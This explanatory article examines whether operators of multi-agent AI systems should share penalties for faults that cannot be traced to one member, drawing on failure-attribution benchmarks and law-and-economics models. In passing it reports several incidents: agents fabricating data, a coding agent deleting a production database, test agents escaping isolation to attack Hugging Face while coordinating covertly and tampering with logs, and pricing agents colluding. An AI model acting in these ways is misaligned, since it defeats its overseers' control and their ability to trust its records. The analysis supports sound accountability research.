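# Shared liability for untraceable faults in multi-agent AI systems

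## What a group penalty is and when it is considered

A multi-agent AI system is a set of software agents, most of them driven by large language models, that divide a task and pass work to one another. The agents increasingly belong to different companies. When the task goes wrong, a court or a platform may know that the fault lay somewhere in the system but be unable to show where. One response is a group penalty, which every member pays without anyone having to prove who caused the failure. Lenders, courts and blockchain designers used versions of this rule before anyone considered it for AI agents.

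A column on the news site Observer describes a hypothetical medical case. A patient shares health records with a doctor's system. One agent helps with the diagnosis, another writes the prescription, the pharmacy's agent checks and dispenses it, and a drone delivers it. The wrong medicine arrives. Each company has, at best, a log of what its own system did, and no company's log shows a fault of its own. No log covers the handoffs, such as what the diagnostic agent passed to the prescribing agent or what the pharmacy received and checked. According to the column, a chain like this is a few years away.

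A smaller failure of the same kind has already happened. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named after the list. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, all four agents then searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, put the lost time at more than eight hours per agent. They think the file was responsible for much of this, because each agent that came across it took it as proof that the list was real. It is hard to divide responsibility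 for the lost time between the agent that made up the list, the agent that created the file and the others that trusted it, even though the records were adequate.

### Faults, penalties and who pays them

An unattributable fault is a failure that investigators know came from a group but cannot trace to a particular member with the available evidence. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The record of the chain of events may have gaps. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable on their own. They call this last case "diffuse causation", and here investigators can attribute the harm only to the participating agents together.

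Reid and colleagues treat gaps in the record and hard-to-find steps as problems to be solved by better record-keeping. That seems optimistic for the hard-to-find steps. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of multi-agent systems, cites a benchmark on which the best log-reading methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

Lawyers have drawn a similar distinction. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports discussions that the authority convened among more than 20 members of the country's legal community. They separated a problem of evidence from a problem of principle. Cost, time or trade secrecy may stop anyone from establishing the facts. Even when all the facts are known, it may be unclear who is to blame, or in what proportions.

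Many failures that involve several companies are still attributable in this sense. For example, a coding agent deleted the production database of a firm called PocketOS. According to *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, published by Tom's Hardware, the founder blamed both Cursor, the coding tool, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, the infrastructure provider, whose systems had wiped the backups. The sequence of events was clear. The remaining dispute was over how to divide the blame, which a rule for unattributable faults does not address.

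The developer and the operator are the two roles that matter for who pays. The developer is the company that trained the model an agent runs on. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and pays its penalties. IMDA's list of actors is longer, with separate entries for suppliers of tools, platforms and finished systems, and one company can hold several of these roles. Grouping agents by developer can give quite different results from grouping them by operator. The AI Village had agents from several developers but only one operator, so a penalty on "every operator" would have fallen on AI Digest alone. The companies in the pharmacy chain are separate operators, but they may all run the same developer's model.

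Shared liability is any rule under which members of a group share the consequences of a failure. A group penalty is a form of shared liability that penalizes every member without establishing who was at fault. This definition is narrower than the one in the experimental literature, where Philipp Chapkovski uses "collective sanctions" for any sanction on an entire group for one member's misbehaviour, even when the culprit is known.

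### Three reasons for making a group pay

Proposals for shared liability rest on three different reasons, and advocates often run them together.

One reason to consider a group penalty is that nobody can find the culprit. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan describes an agent built by company X that hands a task to an agent built by company Y, which calls a third built by company Z. The interaction between them causes harm. The law has rules for losses caused by several wrongdoers, but to apportion fault a court needs to know what instructions and data passed at each handoff, and most multi-agent systems keep no such record. Srinivasan would therefore require logging at every handoff and give each agent a verifiable identity that can be traced to its developer. If legislators did so and the logs were clear enough to use, part of this reason for group penalties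 would disappear, but there would still be cases in which the harm had no single cause.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also accepts that when agents delegate decisions to one another, no single agent may be fully responsible. It cites corporate law as a precedent, which holds a firm liable as one entity without identifying the employee at fault. The precedent fits imperfectly, because a firm's managers can retrain or dismiss the person responsible after the firm has paid, while nobody has that authority across a chain of separate companies.

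A group penalty is also considered when the culprit is known but cannot pay. If an operator with assets of 50 causes harm of 200, either the victim or somebody else in the group must absorb the remaining 150. Contracts along the chain may not cover the shortfall, because a supplier's promise to reimburse its customer almost certainly has a cap, according to the Observer column. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reported that a panel in Washington in October 2026 discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Under that law, American nuclear operators all contribute when one plant's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. Such a scheme compensates victims but need not make anyone more careful. Limited assets also weaken deterrence, because an operator with 50 to lose has no reason to fear a fine of 500 more than a fine of 50.

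The remaining reason is that members are better placed than outsiders to watch one another. This reason can apply even when the culprit is easy to find and rich. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners and Scapegoats*, found only a few articles that analyse collective liability as a policy tool. Those articles claim that members who would all have to pay have a reason to monitor each other before any harm occurs, and to come forward afterwards with information that identifies the culprit. Dillbary and Miceli call this literature largely informal and dependent on eclectic, mostly historical examples, and say that, with a few exceptions, it ignores the harm collective liability does to the innocent.

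The threat of a group penalty can reveal information only if some member has it. For example, if the pharmacy's staff noticed that prescriptions from one source kept arriving garbled, a threat to fine everybody might prompt them to report it. When the harm came from diffuse causation, no member has anything to report, and the threat only increases the number of people who pay.

It is doubtful whether companies in an AI chain can watch one another at all. Reid and colleagues note that an operator cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of another company's agent, and that each company's logs stay separate unless someone builds a way to join them. Srinivasan points out that a coordinating agent may pick the other agents during the task, so an operator may not even know which agents took part on its behalf. The opacity that makes a fault hard to trace therefore also makes it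 hard for companies to watch one another. This weakens the case for group penalties, because mutual watching may be least feasible where the inability to find the culprit is the strongest argument for them. Operators can still check what they receive, however. A pharmacy can check a prescription against the patient's record without knowing anything about the agent that wrote it.

Much of the evidence on shared liability bears on only one of the three reasons for using it. Tests of fault-tracing software measure how often the faulty agent goes unidentified. An insurance pool can compensate victims for decades even if its members never check each other's work. When borrowers guarantee one another's loans, the lender knows who failed to repay. A good repayment record may therefore show that the borrowers monitor each other well, but it cannot show how a group behaves when nobody knows who was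 at fault.

The reasons also serve different aims. IMDA's working group said that decisions about when the law imposes liability should weigh accountability, compensation and deterrence, among other considerations, against the wish to promote innovation. A group penalty can do well on compensation because more parties can pay, but it does badly on accountability because it charges people who may have done nothing wrong. Its effect on deterrence is harder to judge without numbers.

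### An example with four operators

Suppose four operators each handle one part of a job. Each can take care, which costs 4 per job, or skip it. Care might mean checking incoming work or paying for a more reliable model. If all four are careful, the job still fails 2% of the time, and each careless operator adds 5 percentage points, so the chance of failure with *k* careless operators is 0.02 + 0.05*k*. A failure does 200 of harm to the client.

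| Careless operators | Chance of failure | Total spent on care | Expected harm | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 7% | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| 2 | 12% | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 3 | 17% | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| 4 | 22% | 0 | 44 | 44 |

Expected harm, the average over many jobs, is the chance of failure times 200. Care is worthwhile in this example because one operator's care prevents 0.05 × 200 = 10 of expected harm and costs 4. Each operator who skips it therefore leaves the four operators and the client with a combined loss of 6.

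Without a penalty, the operators will skip it anyway, because the operator saves the 4 and the client suffers the harm. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take too little care when someone else suffers the harm from their carelessness. All four being careless is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no operator can do better by changing only its own choice. An operator who alone became careful would spend 4 and gain nothing.

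Now suppose that an investigator can always tell when an operator's carelessness has caused a failure, and that the operator then pays a fine *F*. Carelessness causes a failure in 5 jobs out of 100, so it costs the operator an average of 0.05*F* per job in fines and saves 4. The two are equal at *F* = 4 / 0.05 = 80, and any larger fine makes care cheaper.

This threshold of 80 holds only if the investigator always finds the culprit. If the investigator finds the culprit in only half of these failures, and otherwise fines nobody, the threshold doubles to 160. This is one reason designers put so much work into tracing. Some blockchains take fines from money that participants deposited in advance, a practice called slashing. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for a market of AI agents, combines such deposits with a method for isolating the faulty step, so that careful agents elsewhere in the chain do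 not pay for it.

Without an investigator, each of the four operators could be made to pay *F* whenever the job fails. An operator's carelessness still makes failure 5 percentage points more likely, so it adds 0.05*F* to what that operator can expect to pay. In theory, a fine of 80 on everyone therefore gives each operator the same reason to be careful as a fine of 80 charged only to the operator at fault. However, the economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that penalties adding up to exactly the harm are generally too weak. A group penalty also makes careful operators pay for failures they did not cause, including those that happen 2% of the time even when everyone is careful.

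Free-riding is one of two kinds of behaviour that could undermine this result. An operator free-rides when it saves the cost of care or checking by relying on others to supply it. In the example, a large enough fine prevents this because each operator's care lowers the risk by the same amount whatever the others do. Real chains rarely work this way. If one good check at the end would catch everyone's mistakes, for instance, each operator would prefer that another do it.

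Collusion means that members coordinate for their own benefit against the purpose of the rule, for example by hiding failures. When only the culprit pays, the other three members have little reason to help with a cover-up, but when all four pay, they all gain from one. Reid and colleagues describe agents that arrive at forbidden coordination while running, without instructions from their operators and sometimes without exchanging a message. Their main example is pricing agents that settle on high prices by watching one another. The question for anyone designing a group penalty is whether making everyone pay leads to the care expected from the arithmetic, or to free-riding and collusion instead.

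## Finding out whether the fault can be traced

It makes sense to look for the culprit before penalising a whole group. Whether the search can succeed depends on why the fault is hard to trace.

Missing records are the simplest obstacle. If the companies in the pharmacy chain had logged their handoffs, an investigator could have compared what the prescribing agent sent with what the pharmacy received.

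Other failures arise from interactions between agents that all followed their specifications. Suppose the diagnostic agent reports a dose per day and the prescribing agent expects a dose per meal. Each agent works as its own company intended, but nobody specified the unit for the handoff. With a complete log, investigators could explain how the patient took three times the right amount, but they would find no broken rule.

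Faults by different agents can also leave identical evidence. Suppose the prescribing company's log records an allergy warning as sent, but the pharmacy's log has no trace of it. The prescribing agent may have logged a warning it never sent, or the pharmacy's agent may have received the warning and dropped it. More detail in either log would not show which happened, but sending every message through a neutral relay would. For some blockchain faults, researchers have proved that no evidence available to the participants could tell the suspects apart, as a later section explains.

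### The failure-attribution task

In computer science, failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that made a multi-agent system fail. The main test for it is Who&When, the 2025 benchmark used to produce the accuracy figures that *AUDITA* cites. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of agents designed by hand, and 126 came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically. Experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and resolved their disagreements over several rounds.

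The label depends on a definition. One agent acts at each step of a run. A step is decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would have turned failure into success. Several steps may meet this condition, so the labellers take the earliest:

*i*\* = the smallest *i* such that correcting step *i* would have saved the run.

The agent at fault is the one that acted at step *i*\*. A method's agent accuracy is the share of logs in which it identifies the right agent, and its step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step.

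Taking the earliest step is a convention, and other benchmarks use different ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, which places the fault at the point where failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under the Who&When definition the first agent is at fault, because correcting the invention would have saved the run. Under the TraceElephant definition the second agent is at fault, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. In the pharmacy chain, the choice of definition would decide whether the prescribing company or the pharmacy pays.

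For runs that no single correction would have saved, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame to the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. This always produces one culprit, even when several agents contributed almost equally.

### How often the methods find the culprit

The table gives the best results on each benchmark's full set of logs.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | How experts labelled them | Best agent accuracy | Best step accuracy |
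|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, team designed by hand | 58 | Consensus on one culprit | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, teams assembled automatically | 126 | Consensus on one culprit | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Consensus on one culprit, using full records | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| MP-Bench | 289 | Three separate opinions, all kept | No single right answer | No single right answer |

Three of the four Who&When figures come from a method that Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, and the fourth, 68.8%, comes from an earlier method called CHIEF. Their software starts from the wrong final answer and works backwards through the steps that supplied information for it. It then goes forwards, marking where an error entered, where it spread and where an agent corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. These searches yield at most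 four possible faults, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The software does not rerun anything, so this judgement is untested.

This is a large improvement on giving a model the whole log. In the same comparison, that approach found the right step in 15.9% of the automatically assembled runs, while random guessing found it in 19.1%. Even so, the new method identifies the wrong agent in about a quarter of the hand-designed runs and a third of the automatically assembled ones. If fines were based on its results, an innocent operator would pay in those cases. The next two sections discuss how a fine should vary with this accuracy.

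The step scores weaken the case further. Only one agent acts at each step, so a method that finds the right step also finds the right agent. On the hand-designed runs, the method found the right agent in 43 logs but the right step in only 19. It therefore blamed the right agent for the wrong step in 24 logs, more than half of its correct accusations. An operator could reasonably contest a penalty on those grounds, even if its agent was to blame.

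Newer models do somewhat better without special software. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave Who&When logs directly to several of them. Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of hand-designed runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of automatically assembled ones. The percentages fit test sets of 28 hand-designed and 63 automatically assembled logs, about half of each collection. One log therefore changes the hand-designed score by 3.6 points, and a lead of eight points over Liao and colleagues' method amounts to about two logs.

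Existing models may also have room for improvement. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the internal activations of a small open model, Qwen 7B, while it processed a log. The classifier picked the right step in 47.6% of the automatically assembled runs. When the researchers prompted the model to pick the step, the best of three methods reached 14.3%. The model had apparently encoded much of the relevant information without using it in its answer.

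Faults are harder to trace in long logs. According to Wang and colleagues, the leading methods in the original Who&When tests found the right step about 15% of the time in logs of 10 steps, and almost never in logs approaching 100 steps. Liao and colleagues report that their method's step accuracy holds up relatively well in runs of up to 130 steps, although its agent accuracy falls on some of the longer ones. Their tests included only 9 to 11 logs in each length band, too few to establish a trend. A commercial system that runs for days would produce far longer logs than any of these.

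### How much better records would help

Who&When logs record each agent's output but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably identify the agent at fault from outputs alone. An agent that gives a wrong answer may have reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a wrong input, and the output looks the same either way.

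TraceElephant lets researchers measure how much accuracy is lost when records are incomplete. Its 220 failed runs include every input, all tool use, each agent's setup and the system's design. With this full record, the best method that only reads records named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Those scores fell to 56% and 19% without the inputs, and to 54% and 17% when the setup and design information was also removed. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy to 33.3% but barely changed agent accuracy.

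Full records thus raise agent accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but the investigator still accuses the wrong agent in a third of cases. For those scores, the investigator also had the correct answer to the original task. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, agent accuracy with full records dropped to 59.1%. These results support the previous section's doubt that hard-to-find steps are mainly a record-keeping problem.

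Some errors, such as contradictions between distant steps or failures of coordination, appear only when someone reads the whole log. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that examine agents one at a time do badly on these errors. In its method, a model reads the whole log, decides what kind of error occurred, and then identifies which agents were responsible. Companies that keep separate logs cannot use this method until they combine them.

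All of these benchmarks also use systems that a single research team ran in full, on public question sets and coding tasks. Nobody involved had money at stake or a reason to withhold logs. Fault tracing could easily be less accurate in a dispute between companies.

### When experts blame different agents

The benchmarks so far have assumed that each failure has one correct culprit. Kim and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They built MP-Bench from 289 logs and hired three experts, screened through interviews and trial cases. Each expert worked alone, marked every step that contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. Kim and colleagues kept all three opinions without trying to reconcile them.

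The experts disagreed about which steps to blame in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. In one example, an expert thought the agents had made a mistake by writing code before searching the web, while another thought this was acceptable. Even when such attributions name different agents, In and colleagues regard them all as valid.

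A rule that requires one culprit is partly arbitrary in such cases, because its result depends on which expert the tribunal consults. An accused operator can find another expert who honestly blames somebody else. Contracts could reduce the problem by stating in advance what each agent must do. If the pharmacy's agent has a duty to check every prescription against the patient's record, experts don't have to argue about whether it should have. A tribunal could also penalise a single operator only when all the experts agree. MP-Bench already ranks steps by the share of experts who blamed them.

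The 60% figure probably overstates the problem for liability, because two disputed steps may belong to the same agent, or to two agents with the same operator. The experts who labelled TraceElephant's logs agreed more about agents than about steps when they first worked independently. They scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

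In and colleagues also think earlier benchmarks understated language models' ability by marking reasonable answers as wrong. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the experts' different attributions. That would make the models useful for drawing up a short list of suspects, but it would not help a rule that has to choose one of them.

### The Accountability Horizon

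Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more sweeping claim. They offer a proof that, once AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can properly divide responsibility among the individuals involved. They consider a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and they set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome into shares:

- Only members whose actions changed the probability of the outcome receive a share.
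- No member's share is larger than the probability that the member could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew and acting as it did.
- At least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The proof concerns loops in which an AI agent's output influences a person, whose response then influences the agent. It measures each agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how much of its behaviour falls outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes is independent of the supervisor's beliefs. Let *A* be the lowest result among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can then foresee an outcome of the loop with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the second condition, no share can exceed 1 − *A* either. In a loop of *n* members, the shares total at most *n*(1 − *A*), so they can reach 1 only if

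*A* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*.

This limit, called the Accountability Horizon, is about 0.67 for a loop of three members. If *A* is 0.70, the shares total at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, so at least a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to any member. Extra auditing does not help unless it also makes the agents less autonomous.

The proof rests on three further assumptions. Each agent's behaviour must combine a part that follows human wishes with a part of its own. Members must be able to foresee an outcome if and only if they can affect it. Disturbances must die down as they travel round the loop, so that the loop settles into one stable state. The analysis also assumes that the connections between members are fixed.

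Real deployments don't always meet these assumptions. The theorem does not apply to the pharmacy chain because it runs in one direction, but a coding agent that revises its work after each reviewer comment does form a loop. If a coordinating agent picks its partners during the task, the connections are not fixed. The AI Village's long search for an invented mailing list seems to have been an error that reinforced itself instead of dying down.

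No one has shown that deployed systems are beyond the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga analyze three invented cases. The hospital system has an *A* of 0.175 and the trading system has an *A* of 0.621, both below 0.67, while the system for government offices has no loop. They also simulated 3,000 groups, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is self-consistent.

The foresight condition causes a more basic difficulty because accidents are usually unlikely. Suppose one of the four operators from the previous section is careless, and the job therefore fails 7% of the time. An operator who knew exactly how careful the others were could have given failure a probability of only 0.07, so the four shares total at most 0.28. The conditions are impossible to meet here, even though the example has no loop and needs no autonomous agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a proper division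 always exists below the horizon, but they assume in their proof that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false for rare accidents.

Courts do not cap responsibility in this way. As Keith summarises it, negligence generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. A driver who runs a red light can owe the full cost of a crash that had one chance in a thousand of happening. The theorem therefore gives a tribunal little reason to stop looking for a culprit. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, which is the premise of a group penalty.

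### Tracing to a company, a model or an agent

The theorem divides responsibility among people and AI agents, but a penalty falls on an operator. At the panel Keith reported on, the lawyer Aaron Rieke said, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." An investigator may be able to identify the company even without knowing which agent was at fault.

A breach in July 2026 shows the difference. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents running on them escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant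 to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

All of those agents had one operator, so blame was simple to assign for the purpose of compensation. Even so, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible only after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and found them already revoked.

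The source of the fault is less clear within the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one unreleased research model, though several models were involved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) lists what METR would like independent investigations to establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

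The agents also behaved differently from one another. A passage that readers of the *Brief independent investigation* discussed on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A penalty on every agent would have included that one. This makes no practical difference here, because OpenAI is the only operator and pays for all of them. If the agents had belonged to ten companies, some companies might have run only agents that stayed out of the attack, and investigators would have had to trace each message to an operator before they could spare those companies.

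How far an investigator must trace a fault therefore depends on who runs the agents and what the penalty is for. For compensation, identifying the company is enough. Preventing a repeat may require tracing the fault to the model or the training run, which outsiders can examine only with the developer's cooperation. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share an agreed set of rules, and open environments with no common authority. The Hugging Face agents came from a deployment under one organisation, which could collect the evidence in one place. When several organisations are involved, someone has to arrange beforehand for their evidence to be brought together.

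### What to record before deployment

The first thing to record is each agent's identity. The verifiable identity that Srinivasan proposes should be traceable to the agent's operator as well as its developer, and every message and action should include it. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. Until such standards exist, companies can agree on a shared register of agents and refuse work from any agent not on it.

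Both sides should record what passed between them at each handoff, and when. A digital signature lets the receiver prove what the sender sent, but not that a message failed to arrive. Where a lost message could do serious harm, both companies should therefore send messages through a relay that neither controls.

Each agent's record should also contain everything it received before it acted, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of its tools. TraceElephant gives the best evidence for this requirement, since removing the inputs lowered agent accuracy by about ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues collected the inputs without modifying the agents, using software that sits between the agents and the model and copies every request and response. When the agents belong to different companies, each operator would have to run something similar. If the inputs include patients'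 data or trade secrets, the companies could deposit the full record with a third party who opens it only after a failure.

An agent may behave differently after an update, so the record should identify the exact model, standing instructions and tools in use at the time. An investigator can then rerun the disputed step with the same setup. The record should also state each agent's duties, especially which agent had to check another's work. Without that, as the example of the invented fact showed, even a complete log can support a case against either of two agents.

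Finally, the agents must not be able to tamper with the log. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to get away with cheating. An operator who would owe a penalty also has a motive to alter the log, so a copy should go immediately to someone with no stake in the verdict.

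## Choosing between one suspect, every member and nobody

In most of the best results, tracing still identifies the wrong agent in a quarter to a third of cases. Someone setting a penalty on that evidence can fine the operator of the identified agent, fine every operator in the chain, or fine nobody and leave the victim with the loss.

*Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) compares fining one suspect with fining everyone in a group. In its model, one of *n* people has committed an offence, and nobody knows which. An enforcer who wants a single suspect spends *c* on detection and picks the real offender with probability *q*. Detection costs more when *q* or *n* is higher. An enforcer who fines the whole group spends nothing on detection and is certain to reach the offender, but also fines *n* − 1 innocent people. Each dollar an innocent person pays costs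 society *σ*.

The better choice depends on the penalty's purpose. Miceli and Segerson found nearly the opposite of what one might expect, which is that group punishment suits deterrence because more people face a fine, and individual punishment suits fairness because fewer innocent people pay.

### When the punishment should fit the offence

By fairness, Miceli and Segerson mean that the offender receives a punishment in proportion to the offence, which is close to retribution. The offence has already happened, so its effect on future behaviour does not count. They write *B*(*F*) for the benefit to society of fining the real offender an amount *F*. This benefit rises until the fine fits the offence and falls after that, because an excessive fine is also unfair. The net benefits are:

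- one suspect: *qB*(*F*) − (1 − *q*)*σF* − *c*
- every member: *B*(*F*) − (*n* − 1)*σF*

*Collective Responsibility* (Miceli, 2013) gives a simpler version in which the size of the penalty is fixed. Suppose there are four suspects, punishing the offender is worth 100, and punishing an innocent person is worth −20. Punishing all four is worth 100 − 60 = 40. Punishing one chosen by lot has a one-in-four chance of gaining 100 and a three-in-four chance of losing 20, so it is worth 25 − 15 = 10 on average. If it is worth punishing one suspect at random, it is therefore worth four times as much to punish all four.

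Investigating first can make punishing one suspect better than punishing everyone. If an investigation reduces the payoff by 5 and identifies the culprit with probability *q*, punishing the suspect it produces is worth 100*q* − 20(1 − *q*) − 5. This exceeds 40, the value of punishing everyone, when *q* is above about 0.54.

The result also depends on how much society minds punishing the innocent. If each wrongful punishment counts as a harm of 40 instead of 20, punishing everyone has a net value of 100 − 120 = −20, which is worse than doing nothing. Punishing the suspect is then worthwhile only if *q* is above about 0.32. If detection is less accurate than that, the enforcer should punish nobody.

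Miceli and Segerson think these conditions describe ancient law fairly well. Detection was poor, and revenge was a large part of what people wanted from punishment. Under the Code of Hammurabi, a robbery victim who could not identify the robber could claim compensation from the city where the robbery took place.

### When the aim is deterrence

A penalty can deter only if it affects a future decision. In the deterrence version of the model, a potential offender compares the gain from the offence with the expected fine, which is *F* if the enforcer fines everyone and *qF* if the enforcer fines one suspect.

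Suppose the enforcer can fine each of four people 80, or draw one by lot and fine that person 320. The offender can expect to pay 80 either way. The three innocent members pay 240 in total under the group fine and 240 on average under the lottery, because there is a three-in-four chance that one of them pays 320. Only the average matters here, so the larger fine fully makes up for the smaller chance of paying it, and the two rules are equally good. They were not equally good in the fairness version, because a fine four times too large was a bad fit for the offence.

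If the enforcer can pay for detection, it will do so only when the improvement is worth the cost, so fining one suspect is never worse than the lottery. Since the lottery is already as good as fining everyone, group punishment is never better than fining one suspect. Miceli and Segerson reached the same conclusion in the version that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 2007.

This proof's most important assumption is that an individual fine can be as large as necessary. If the offender cannot pay 320, the lottery no longer deters as well as the group fine.

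The model also has exactly one offender, in a group of fixed size, and the enforcer always punishes someone. When causation is diffuse, there is no single offender. If every agent acted reasonably and no operator could have prevented the harm by taking more care, every fine falls on an innocent operator and deters nothing.

Potential offenders in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount they pay. A risk-averse operator would consider a one-in-four chance of losing 320 worse than a certain loss of 80, which strengthens the case for fining one suspect.

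Deterrence also requires the enforcer to commit itself in advance. The legal scholar Saul Levmore has suggested threatening each member of a group with more than the whole loss unless somebody identifies the culprit. In Miceli's illustration, a victim has lost $500 and each suspect faces a bill of $600, so the culprit would save $100 by confessing. Levmore recognized that a culprit who expects the court not to bill everyone $600 has no reason to confess.

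In the basic model, the other members play no part in finding the offender. If the threat of a group fine leads them to hand over the right person, group punishment becomes more attractive under both aims, although sufficiently accurate detection is still better. Miceli and Segerson are cautious about this benefit because a group under threat has a reason to hand over someone, guilty or not.

### The four operators again

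In the earlier example, any number of the four operators may be careless, but it leads to the same comparison.

Care costs an operator 4 per job, and skipping it raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. A fine of 80 is therefore enough to deter carelessness if tracing always identifies the right operator. If tracing identifies the right operator in only a share *q* of the failures that carelessness causes, and only the identified operator pays, the fine must rise to 80/*q*.

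The larger fine also costs careful operators more. If all four are always careful, 2% of jobs still fail. Suppose tracing identifies a suspect in these cases too, with each of the four equally likely. Each operator then loses 0.02 × ¼ × 80/*q* = 0.4/*q* per job on average. If all four are fined 80 instead, each loses 0.02 × 80 = 1.6.

| Who pays | Accuracy *q* | Fine needed | Average loss per careful operator, per job |
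|---|---|---|---|
| Named operator | 1.00 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Named operator | 0.80 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Named operator | 0.70 | 114 | 0.57 |
| Named operator | 0.50 | 160 | 0.80 |
| Named operator | 0.25 | 320 | 1.60 |
| All four | not needed | 80 | 1.60 |

The two rules cost careful operators the same at *q* = 0.25, the accuracy an investigator would achieve by guessing. Any tracing method more accurate than guessing makes the individual fine cheaper for them, and even one that is wrong half the time halves their cost.

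Fining nobody is a poor choice in this example. Without a penalty, all four operators are careless and each job costs 44 in care and expected harm, compared with 20 if all are careful. A group fine saves that 24 but takes 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 per job from careful operators. Fining nobody would be better only if each unit wrongly taken counted as a loss of more than 24 / 6.4 = 3.75.

The answer changes if failures are less harmful. If a failure did 60 of harm instead of 200, one operator's care would prevent 0.05 × 60 = 3 of expected harm but still cost 4. Care would not be worth its cost, so it would not be worth fining operators to encourage it.

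### When operators cannot pay enough

Now suppose that no operator can lose more than 100, because that is all it has or all it deposited. A fine of 80/*q* stays within this limit only if *q* is at least 0.8, and most of the best tracing results are lower. At *q* = 0.7, the largest possible fine costs a careless operator 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 3.5 per job, so it still gains 0.5 by being careless. A fine of 80 on everyone is within the limit and works without tracing. This limit on losses is therefore the main argument for a group fine when the aim is deterrence.

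Dillbary and Miceli added this limit to the model. They also let the enforcer choose how many people to punish, where Miceli and Segerson had allowed only one or all. In their example, one of 200 protesters breaks a window worth $500. If the enforcer ignores the harm to innocent people, it has no reason to look for the culprit. It can fine all 200 protesters $500 each, fine 50 chosen at random $2,000 each, or fine one chosen at random $100,000. Each protester's expected fine is $500 under all three rules, so the rules deter equally well.

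The size of the group then depends on how much each person can pay. If nobody can pay more than $2,000, the enforcer must fine at least 50 people. If nobody can pay more than $400, even fining all 200 deters too little. Such rules can also be harsh, since each of the three fines that deter fully collects $100,000 for $500 of damage.

Dillbary and Miceli reach a different answer when they count wrongful punishment as a harm. The enforcer should then punish more than one person only if the fine is already at its upper limit.

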